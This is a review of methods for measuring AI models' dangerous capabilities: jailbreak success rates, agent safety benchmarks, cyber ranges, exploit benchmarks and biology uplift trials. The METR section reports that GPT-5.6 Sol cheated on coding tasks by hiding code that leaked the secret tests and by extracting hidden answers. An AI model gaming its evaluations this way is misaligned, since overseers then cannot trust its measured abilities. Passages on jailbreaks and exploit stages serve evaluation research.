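Here α is the true success rate, TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of real successes that the grader passes, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of failures that it passes. Suppose α is 50% for two models. The grader passes 90% of the first model's successes and 30% of its failures, so the reported rate is 60%. It passes 76% of the second model's successes and 16% of its failures, so the reported rate is 46%. The reported rates differ even though the grader is right 80% of the time for both models. To detect this problem, researchers have to check the grader separately for each model, which they rarely do.

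Question sets can also include requests that aren't clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" requests, one of which asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activity, they judged that only one clearly did. A model that answers the other nine isn't necessarily unsafe, but its answers raise the attack success rate.

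### Whether the answer is correct

Judging whether a weapon design would work takes expertise that most graders lack. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem by using harmless questions with known answers. They trained or instructed models to refuse questions about mathematics or biology, then used eight jailbreaks to get past the refusals, and checked the answers. In another version, they reworded mathematics problems to sound dangerous, so that a model's ordinary safety training would make it refuse.

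They measured non-refusal and correctness separately. The *jailbreak tax* is the share of its accuracy that a model loses:

tax = (B − J) / B

The tax is (B − J)/B, where B is the original model's accuracy before the researchers made it refuse, and J is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it answers. If accuracy falls from 90% to 45%, the tax is 50%. Jailbreaks that were about equally good at preventing refusals had very different taxes. Some barely reduced accuracy, while the worst reduced accuracy in mathematics by 92%.

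In 2025, it seemed somewhat reassuring that an attacker who got past a model's safeguards might find it too impaired to help. This is less reassuring for more capable models. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic tested 28 jailbreaks on the company's Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice questions on biology and other sciences. Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7% when it could reason at length. The researchers recommend that developers' safety arguments not rely on jailbreaks making a model much less capable.

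Multiple-choice questions can understate the loss, because a model that has lost all its knowledge still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. The questions were also harmless stand-ins for weapons work. Still, the difference between the models is large, and an attacker would presumably pick a jailbreak that causes little loss rather than an average one.

### One attempt or hundreds

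If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 90 attempts will produce at least one success about 60% of the time, and 392 attempts will do so 98% of the time.

Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a comparison in which researchers reported an 89% success rate for their new jailbreak and 31% for an older one. The researchers collected 392 responses per request with the new jailbreak and graded the most promising, but collected only one per request with the older jailbreak. The two percentages measure different things, so they can't show which jailbreak works better.

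Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a small model from 2023, without any jailbreak. With one response per request, none passed any of the three graders. With 100 responses per request, half of the requests had at least one response that passed the grader using the StrongREJECT instructions. One of the researchers read the responses and put the figure at about 42%, which he calls an informal judgement.

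These extra attempts help an attacker more if he can recognise a success. Someone breaking into a server knows when he is in and can ignore the failures, but someone with 100 different answers to a question about a pathogen, only one of them right, may have no way to pick it out. A success rate of one in 100 is therefore more worrying in hacking than in biology, unless the attacker is already an expert.

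### An audit of safety benchmarks for agents

*Agents* are AI systems that act through tools, such as a web browser or an email account. *Safety, or Just Capability?*, from July 2026, examines four benchmarks of agent safety, using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025.

In the R-Judge benchmark, a model reads 571 records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The main score, F1, combines precision (the share of the model's "unsafe" labels that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model labels unsafe).

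F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 52.7% and a recall of 100%. Its F1 score is 0.690, higher than those of five of the 21 models with valid results. Those five scored between 0.30 and 0.57, even though all could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some degree. F1 gives no direct credit for recognising a safe record. The program's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its success rates on safe and unsafe records, is 0.5, the same as tossing a coin.

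AgentHarm, another of the four, gives agents harmful tasks and measures how much of each they complete, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails looks as safe as one that refuses. Of the 18 models with results on the three most widely completed benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm safety score, 0.89. It was also one of the weakest on science questions, and on R-Judge it correctly labelled only 4% of the safe records. The audit doesn't establish why it did so well on AgentHarm, but incompetence could be part of the reason. If so, a more capable version with the same willingness to do harm would look less safe.

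The benchmarks also rank the models differently, which is understandable because judging records and refusing harmful tasks are different abilities, so a developer can't use one score in place of another. AgentHarm scores did correlate fairly strongly (0.72) with scores on jailbroken StrongREJECT requests, after an adjustment for general knowledge. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation is some evidence that they measure it consistently, but not that either measures safety in general. The audit ran each model only once per benchmark, and newer models might rank differently.

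### Tasks scored by a program

A program can grade an agent's task by checking whether the agent submitted the right secret, or whether its code passes a set of tests. A pass shows only that the final output satisfied the check. An agent can pass without using the skill being tested if it remembered the solution, guessed it, or found a shortcut, as when the model in an earlier example deleted the file it was supposed to match. A faulty checker can also fail an agent that succeeded. For example, if it expects a space at the end of the secret, it will reject a model that broke in and copied the visible characters correctly.

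Testers also have to decide when to stop a run. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* describes two hacking tasks, one with a limit of 100 steps and the other with a limit of 1,000. A model that would have succeeded on step 101 fails the first task. Irregular objects that a fixed limit mixes the model's ability with an arbitrary boundary, and proposes reporting a cost alongside the success rate:

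expected cost per success = total cost of all runs / number of successful runs

On the task with the shorter limit, which involved a misused encryption scheme, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs. Each run cost $3.81 on average, so each success cost about $224. On the other task, the success rate was 4.16% and each success cost about $965. Irregular thinks testers should regard such tasks as practically solved, because many criminals could afford to keep trying.

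That is reasonable for an attacker who can try many targets and loses nothing by failing. It is less convincing when the target is a company whose security team may notice the first failed attempt, and Irregular acknowledges that cost matters less in such cases. The estimate can also be imprecise, because a rate of 1.7% might come from two successes in 118 runs, and one success more or fewer would change the estimated cost considerably. If a model never succeeds, Irregular recommends reporting how much the testers spent, because failure after $2 of testing is much weaker evidence of inability than failure after $10,000.

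### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) published a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which the definition of success largely determined the result. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

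GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software.

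METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. When METR discarded the runs with cheating, the estimate rose to 71 hours, with an interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). When METR counted cheating as success, the estimate was over 270 hours.

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails four, and cheats on three. Its success rate is 30% if the testers count cheating as failure, 43% if they discard the cheating runs, and 60% if they count cheating as success. Only the last rule gives a rate above 50%, so only that rule would put the time horizon beyond the length of these tasks.

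None of the three rules measures what the model could have done honestly. Counting cheating as failure probably underestimates the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, because the model cheated on them. The estimates of 11.3 and 71 hours also depend on METR noticing the cheating, since any it missed would count as success. METR thinks the wording of its instructions may have affected how often the model cheated.

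METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of its competitors, based on the general trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

The cheating runs contain evidence about hacking ability that isn't reflected in the time horizon, because METR usually scores cheating as failure. Extracting hidden information from a grading system is closer to a real attack than most coding tasks are.

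## Simulated networks and real software flaws

*Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains why the institute went beyond capture-the-flag tasks and began building cyber ranges. Most capture-the-flag tasks run on a handful of Linux machines that can all reach one another, so a quick scan reveals the whole network. They rarely contain false trails, and few have realistic security monitoring.

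### How "The Last Ones" works

AISI builds its ranges from virtual machines, simulated computers running on its own servers. The designers can use several operating systems, put firewalls between parts of the network, and leave a document on one machine that helps an intruder on another. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the range called "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines in four sub-networks. The model starts inside the network, as if someone had already got it past the company's outer defences.

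In the attack described in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the model has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. On the way, it maps the network, exploits flaws, steals passwords, moves between machines and works out what unfamiliar programs do. The designers divided the attack into 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, so a run that stops early still gets partial credit.

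In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, completed 16. This average helps compare models that never finish, but it doesn't measure harm. A model that completes 16 steps may have stolen nothing from the database. It can also be hard to tell why a model got stuck. AISI notes that it may lack the hacking skill for the next step or be unable to carry out a long plan.

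AISI limited each run to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview's results kept improving up to that limit, and AISI expects them to improve further with a higher limit.

### What ten runs can establish

Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 7% to 65%. Three or more successes would be very unlikely if the true rate were 7%, as would three or fewer if it were 65%.

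In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also reported 3 of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The interval for the newer Mythos Preview's 6 of 10 is 26% to 88%, which overlaps heavily with the interval for 3 of 10. Two models that both had a true rate of 45% would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. AISI's industrial-control range, "Cooling Tower", provides better evidence of improvement, because the newer Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and the older version never did.

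With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the interval would shrink to between 21% and 40%. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt with Opus 4.6 cost about $85, so 100 would cost about $8,500. Newer models may cost more, and Ghanem says that AISI often has only a short time with a model before its release. One genuine success is enough to show that a model can finish the range, so the wide interval matters most for comparing models or predicting how often an attacker would succeed.

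Stronger models now have little of the simulated network left to attack. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, citing AISI's results, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly complete the full simulation.

### What the range leaves out

Besides active defenders and a penalty for setting off alarms, the range lacks defensive tools, according to AISI.

Active defenders respond to an intruder, for example by disconnecting a machine or resetting a stolen password. Without them, a route the model finds early keeps working. A success on the range therefore doesn't show that the model could recover if someone closed its route.

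A step that works on an undefended range might fail against defensive tools, such as software that blocks suspicious programs. The success rate would then fall to zero if every route depends on that step, but would barely change if the model can easily work around the tool. Results from the undefended range can't distinguish these cases.

Setting off alarms carries no penalty, so a noisy run counts as much as a stealthy one and the model has no reason to avoid detection. The result is therefore poor evidence about stealth, since the model may be bad at hiding or may not have tried. Other tests suggest that stealth is a relative weakness. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 52% of attempts at evasion tasks and 100% of attempts at network attacks and exploitation. Its evasion score was barely higher than the 51% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

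The starting point also matters. If attackers get into 10% of the companies they try, and a model completes the rest of the attack 30% of the time, only 3% of attempts succeed from start to finish. AISI's designers also arranged the flaws into a chain that leads to the database, whereas a real network may have no such route or several.

This evidence supports AISI's claim, which is limited to small, weakly defended networks. In February 2025, Ghanem described defensive monitoring as part of a good range, but AISI's ranges still lacked it in July 2026.

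### Ranges with defenders

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested how a defender changes the results. AI attackers succeeded 41% to 100% of the time on ranges where nothing responded to them. The researchers then added Opus 4.6 as a defender in two scenarios. In a simulated military intelligence network, the attackers took none of the 15 machines. In a simulated business network, they needed three times as long and took 45% fewer machines.

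The success rate on an undefended range can therefore be far higher than the rate on a defended one. The size of the difference is uncertain because there were only two scenarios and the defender was an AI model. A human security team might react more slowly but might also know its own network better.

*AgentCyberRange* (2026) combines real flaws in web software, networks modelled on those of businesses, and defences on individual machines. Models completed a substantial share of the tasks and sometimes got past the defences, but they also missed hidden parts of the target, performed very differently from run to run, and left signs that a defender could notice. The paper concludes that models are still far from reliable at complete attacks.

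Testers also need to reset a range properly between runs. RAND observed one model building on progress that a different model had already made, which saved it time and money. A real attacker might do the same on a partly cleaned-up network, but such a success overstates the second model's skill.

### Attacks with more than one route

An *attack tree* is a diagram of the possible routes to a goal. Each step lists what the attacker must already have, such as a password or control of a particular machine. Irregular bases the scenarios in CyScenarioBench on attack trees derived from real incidents. It then builds a new network for each scenario and keeps it private, so that models can't have memorised the solution.

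CyScenarioBench has tests at three levels. A task is a single step, a path is a sequence of steps along one route, and a campaign is a whole operation with several possible routes. The simulated company has employees who respond to deceptive messages with varying caution, and monitoring tools that react to the attacker. In some scenarios, a password appears only in the recording of a simulated meeting. A model has to decide when to abandon a route. "The Last Ones" tests this decision less directly because its flaws form one chain.

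When Irregular announced its scenario tests in *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, no model it had tested could solve any of them. GPT-6 Astra later solved 9 of the 10 CyScenarioBench scenarios at least once and succeeded in 59% of attempts, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular acknowledges that simulated networks can't fully reproduce real defenders and employees, and that its measures of how errors build up over a long attack are still coarse.

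### How much of the work the testers do

Two models can both "exploit a flaw" after receiving very different amounts of help. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) collects 920 past flaws in open-source software. The median program has 613,227 lines of code, and the median fix changes seven lines. The fix shows a model almost exactly where to look, but a model given only the code may have to search all of it.

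The original *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) has 1,507 past flaws and four levels of information. Other tests supply more information or less. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gives the model a description of the flaw and the fix. ExploitGym, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also supplies an input that triggers the flaw. Irregular's FrontierCyber uses current commercial products and names no flaw.

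| Test | What the model receives | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber | A real product and a goal | Find a way in and make it work |
| "The Last Ones" | Access to a network with planted flaws | Find the flaws and link them into an attack |
| CyberGym, level 0 | The program's code | Find a flaw and trigger it |
| CyberGym, level 1 | The code and a description of the flaw | Locate the flaw and trigger it |
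| CyberGym, level 2 | Also a record of where the program crashed | Build an input that causes the crash |
| CyberGym, level 3 | Also the fix | Work backwards from the fix to such an input |
| ExploitBench | The code, a description and the fix | Trigger the flaw and use it to take control |
| ExploitGym | The code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw | Turn the input into a working attack |

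Researchers disagree about which levels are realistic. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) prefers level 1, because a developer who checks a bug report has the code and a description. It objects that levels 2 and 3 leak parts of the solution. Wang and colleagues consider level 3 realistic too, since attackers study published fixes to attack people who haven't installed them. Both can be right, because they consider different users. But success at level 3 is no evidence that a model can discover unknown flaws.

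Finding a flaw seems to be harder than repairing it. Shi and colleagues had agents find a flaw, trigger it and repair it in one continuous task. The agents were good at writing repairs, but they struggled to find and trigger the flaws, which lowered their results for the whole task.

### From a crash to a break-in

Tests on real software can end in a crash, a working attack on a laboratory copy, a flaw that the software's maintainers confirm, or a break-in. News reports can call any of these results "hacking", but the results support very different claims.

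In CyberGym, the model must produce an input that crashes a program. The testers add checks that stop the program when it handles memory wrongly, so a crash is good evidence of a real flaw. It is much weaker evidence of danger, because many flaws give an attacker no useful control and the ordinary program, which lacks the checks, might not even crash. In 2025, the best combinations of model and software passed about 20% of the tasks at level 1.

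CyberGym's success criterion also requires that the input not crash the repaired version, which helps confirm that the model hit the intended flaw. An input that crashes both versions counts as a failure, but some of these failures revealed real problems. Wang and colleagues examined inputs that still caused crashes after the repair and found 17 incomplete repairs and 10 previously unknown flaws.

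Wang and colleagues then let agents search 431 projects without telling them which flaw to look for, and the agents found 25 more previously unknown flaws. The researchers reported the flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 10 by the time the paper came out. Four flaws had received an official identifier. A fix is stronger evidence of a real flaw than a crash is, because someone who knows the program has judged the flaw worth repairing. The lack of a fix is only weak evidence that a flaw isn't real, since maintainers may be busy.

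The owner of a system can confirm a flaw in the same way. AISI staff spent two weeks using several models to look for flaws in a test copy of the institute's research platform. They found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. This is evidence of what experts with models can find in a system they run, which is easier than finding flaws from outside.

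### Progress beyond a crash

Lee and Brumley argue that benchmarks that count a crash as success miss the hardest parts of an attack. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript code from web pages. The benchmark gives credit for 16 capabilities, grouped into five stages. A model first runs the faulty code, then triggers the flaw. Next, it gains some control over memory inside a protective boundary, extends that control beyond the boundary, and finally redirects the program or runs code of its choice.

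The scoring program generates new random values for each check, so a model can't pass by printing an answer it saw earlier. Every model had three attempts at each flaw. The table shows how many of the 41 flaws had at least one attempt that reached each stage. The last column counts only attempts that ran the model's own code.

| Model | Ran the faulty code | Triggered the flaw | Control inside the boundary | Control beyond it | Ran its own code |
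|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If testers had counted only triggered flaws, Mythos Preview would have led GPT-5.5 by 37 to 27, but at the last stage it led by 18 to 0.

Even the last stage falls short of a real break-in. Lee and Brumley kept V8's normal protections on, so the test is more realistic than many others. But OpenAI points out that it doesn't include a full browser, where an attacker would face further barriers. Fixes for the flaws are also already available, so an attack would work only on people who hadn't updated.

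By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI warns that the score may be inflated because the model could have learned about the benchmark's flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to build an attack from the software flaw it was given, then recalled a different known flaw and succeeded with that.

ExploitBench gave Astra full credit for this task. ExploitGym would not have, because it uses an AI judge to confirm that the model used the intended flaw. ExploitGym's rule is better for measuring whether a model can turn a particular bug report into an attack. ExploitBench's rule is closer to an attacker's view, since an attacker can use any working flaw that the victim's software has.

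To reduce the effect of memory, OpenAI built a similar test from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a secondary source that cites OpenAI's announcement, reports that Astra scored 39% on this test. Memory could explain some of the drop from 100%, but the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. Astra wasn't relying on memory alone, because it discovered two unknown flaws during the test and used them in its attacks.

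### Unknown flaws in current products

FrontierCyber comes closer to a real attack because its targets are current products with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular says Astra found unknown flaws in widely used software, including a database system and a mobile device. Irregular says it is reporting the flaws to the parties responsible.

Some of these successes depended on the test's settings. Astra took control of a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had turned off a protection that isolates web content from the rest of the computer. In an ordinary browser, an attacker would need a second flaw to get past that protection.

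Irregular sorts the challenges by predicted difficulty, but the predictions were only roughly right. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. Neither model solved any of the seven "Elite" challenges, but with so few, zero successes are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 41%.

Irregular reported no successful attack on a fully hardened target, meaning one with all its usual protections and more. OpenAI's own tests seem to have gone further. Its experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, web access and up to 64 copies of itself to delegate work to, but no hints. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts then discovered that their copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It also went from an ordinary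 account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

Both sets of results can be accurate, since the targets and resources differed. OpenAI's result is stronger evidence of danger because the attack worked on software that people use. It is also harder to check, because OpenAI ran the test itself and has withheld the products' names while the flaws may remain unfixed.

Neither company's experts aimed these attacks at a member of the public. To break into a person's computer, an attacker would still have to find someone running the vulnerable version, deliver the attack, and avoid detection. Later sections cover test runs in which models did break into real organisations, as well as simulated copies of such attacks.

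### Attackers who can keep trying

Testers usually fix the budget, instructions and supporting software in advance so that they can compare models fairly. An attacker can change all three until something works. In ExploitBench, when prompts urged models to keep going and submit partial work, GPT-5.5 gained control inside V8's boundary on 22 flaws instead of 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on only 8 instead of 16. When Lee and Brumley ran GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's own coding software, it ran its own code through one flaw, which it had never done in the standard setup.

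A fair comparison of models needs the same setup for each, but an attacker would use whichever setup worked best for each target. This freedom probably helps most against software that anyone can download, because an attacker can try a thousand times on his own copy of a browser without anyone noticing the failures.

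## Trials with people and laboratory proxies

Most of the tests so far measure what a model can do by itself. Much of the worry over biological weapons and fraud is about what a person could do with a model's help, so testers also need trials with people.

In a randomised uplift trial, researchers give volunteers the same task and randomly choose which of them may use AI models. This makes the groups alike on average in skill, patience and anything else that might affect the result. If the group with the models does much better, the models are probably the reason.

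### Choosing the comparison

The control group keeps its ordinary tools, such as search engines, textbooks and videos. If it also had access to AI, the trial would understate uplift. This can easily happen by accident now that search engines show AI-written summaries. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had their control group use a search mode without these summaries.

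Vaccaro and colleagues recommend also testing the model alone on the same task, to find out what the people contribute. They measure this with a second ratio:

synergy = (performance of people with the AI system) / (the better of people alone and the AI system alone)

Suppose people alone answer 10% of questions correctly, the model alone answers 60%, and people with the model answer 40%. The uplift ratio is 4, but the synergy ratio is only 0.67, so the people would have done better by copying the model's answers. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that models working alone often beat the novices who used them. On written tasks, the model's own score may therefore be a better guide to the danger than the assisted novices' score, since a novice can learn to copy. This comparison is usually unavailable for laboratory work, which a chatbot can't do alone.

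Some developers compare their model with a rival model instead of with the internet. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus, using Beam or a model called Kimi K3. The Beam group produced fewer plans that scored above zero, and its best plan scored lower. This helps in judging whether releasing Beam would add to the help people can already get, but it can't show uplift over ordinary tools, because nobody worked without AI. If Kimi K3 already gives dangerous help, a model that gives slightly less could still be dangerous.

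### Why the outcome matters more than the number of participants

Adding participants makes an estimate more precise, but it doesn't change what the researchers are estimating. A trial in which 10,000 people write plans could measure very precisely how much models improve those plans, but it couldn't show whether anyone can carry one out.

The choice of outcome also limits how much researchers can learn from a given number of participants. If half of 150 people complete a task, researchers have 75 successes to compare. If only nine complete it, one or two more successes in either group could change the result considerably. Researchers can get more successes by choosing an easier task, but easier tasks are usually further from the harm.

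### The 2025 laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, which ran in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology questions turned off.

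The participants had 39 sessions of four hours each. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, though the virus in the trial was harmless. They had a goal for each task but no instructions, and they could try each task as often as they liked. They also had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of materials, some of them irrelevant. The control group could read online forums but not post on them, and the researchers blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask an expert. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models before the random assignment.

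The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the harmless virus. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed those from different groups together, so the assessors couldn't tell whose work they were judging.

| Outcome | Internet only | With AI models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
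| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 0.79 |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended nearly all sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% | 1.28 |

The models made no detectable difference to the main outcome, but they may have helped people grow cells. If they had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in their favour about 6% of the time. The gap was statistically significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions, but that comparison is less reliable because people chose whether to keep coming, and the models may have influenced that choice. The group with models also finished the cell task about six days earlier.

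Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. On 21 of these steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate. This suggests that the models helped people start and get further, even though they didn't help more people finish.

### What the trial rules out

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that combined evidence from all five tasks. They estimated that AI access multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, the value for no effect, but the model gave an 85.5% probability that access helps. Other versions of the model gave broadly similar results. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the registered outcome.

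Vaccaro and colleagues use a fivefold uplift as their example of the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. With a control rate of 6.6%, a fivefold uplift would mean that about 25 of the 77 people with models finished. Only four did, so the trial is strong evidence against an uplift that large for these novices and these models. A doubling would have meant that about ten finished, and the trial can't exclude a doubling because the control rate is so uncertain. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They had planned it on the assumption that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the group with models would finish.

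When a trial finds no significant difference, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect lies within limits that the researchers set in advance. The 95% confidence interval for the main outcome runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so it would meet an upper limit of 5 but not a limit of 2. Whether the trial is reassuring therefore depends on how much uplift would be dangerous, a judgement that can't be made from the trial itself.

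A small advantage on each task could also become a large one over a long project. If access multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 on each of five independent tasks, it would multiply the chance of completing all five by almost six. The trial doesn't show this effect. The same statistical model estimated a ratio of 1.32 for completing all three core tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. But a real attacker would face far more than three tasks.

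In other ways, the trial was easier than a real project. The participants didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers had simplified some of the work, particularly the DNA task. "Completing the sequence" meant passing three separate tests, without having to carry the same product through from start to finish. These simplifications raise the success rates in both groups, but their effect on uplift is harder to predict, since a model might help more with buying equipment than with handling cells.

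The trial provides little evidence about people who already have training. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts may gain more from models because they can recognise a wrong answer and know what to ask next. But experts also need less help to begin with.

### Poor hands or poor advice

One explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, skill that people learn by practice and can't easily get from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. However, growing cells takes a lot of this skill, and more than half of the control group managed it.

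The models also gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, said they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND that tried to measure how much this bad advice mattered.

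In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right pieces from a collection and then assemble them. Choosing can be done on a computer and requires no manual skill. The researchers found from laboratory notebooks that, of the 60 people with models who requested materials, 27 had used a wrong combination of pieces in their last attempt and four more had used the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them made the right product, a success rate of about 41% for the hands-on part. The original analysis implied a rate of 21%, which made hands-on work seem to be the main obstacle. It counted 56 people as having requested the right pieces, but many of them had requested wrong ones too.

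The 41% could be too high an estimate for everyone, because people who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that those who chose wrongly might also have failed later. Still, the reanalysis weakens the idea that models can't help novices because the difficulty is entirely one of manual skill.

The trial's date also matters. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and cope better with badly written questions. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, a repeat of the trial could find more uplift, but this prediction is based only on transcripts. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory result for 2026 models, although the developer of Beam says its laboratory trials are at an early stage. The evidence on physical work is therefore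 more than a year older than the models people now use, and it shouldn't serve as an upper limit on what those models can do.

Even a large uplift in laboratory skill wouldn't translate directly into attacks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said they would associate a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Presumably they thought other obstacles would remain, such as a lack of materials or of people who want to cause an outbreak. Their figure is a guess about something nobody has observed. Experts and forecasters had also expected 27% of the group with models to complete the core tasks, about five times the actual share.

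### Larger gains on written tasks

Zhang and colleagues found much more uplift when novices answered questions and solved problems on a computer. Across eight sets of biology tasks, novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Participants in the laboratory trial also used several of the same models, so newer models can't be the main reason for the larger gain.

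*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity (2026)*, a review that compares the two studies, concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work. That seems right, but the studies also differed in their participants and methods. Zhang and colleagues tested ten people without scientific backgrounds, who alternated between working with and without the models, and 47 people with scientific and programming backgrounds, most of whom did one task each. The ten answered many questions, but their answers are weaker evidence about novices in general than the same number of answers from hundreds of people would be.

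Scores can also be low even when the ratio between them is high. Hindustan Times reports that on one test of practical virology, novices with models scored 28%, slightly above the 22% average for leading experts. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and they couldn't use AI models or ask colleagues.

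Other trials ask people to write a plan and have graders score it. CSIS cites one, mentioned earlier, in which access to a model multiplied the odds of writing a feasible protocol by 4.7. Odds are successes divided by failures, so the success rate rose by a smaller factor. If 20% of the control group succeeded, for example, their odds would be 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of about 1.18, or a success rate of 54%, which is 2.7 times the control group's rate.

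Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials of its own models, Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, showed notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, which contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. They also warn that earlier uplift trials had as few as eight to ten participants.

Graders can give a plan credit for parts that wouldn't matter in practice. In the Beam trial, graders looked for 14 features that a protocol would need to work. If each feature earned equal credit, a plan with 13 of them would score 93%, but the missing feature could make the whole plan fail in a laboratory. A modest rise in the average score could therefore mean no increase in the number of workable plans, or a large increase if many plans had been one feature short. Researchers should report the number of plans with no fatal error alongside the average score.

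### Harmless organisms and proteins

In a laboratory trial, testers also need a *biological proxy*, which is a harmless organism, virus or protein that people make or study in place of the dangerous organism. Working with the proxy should require similar skills.

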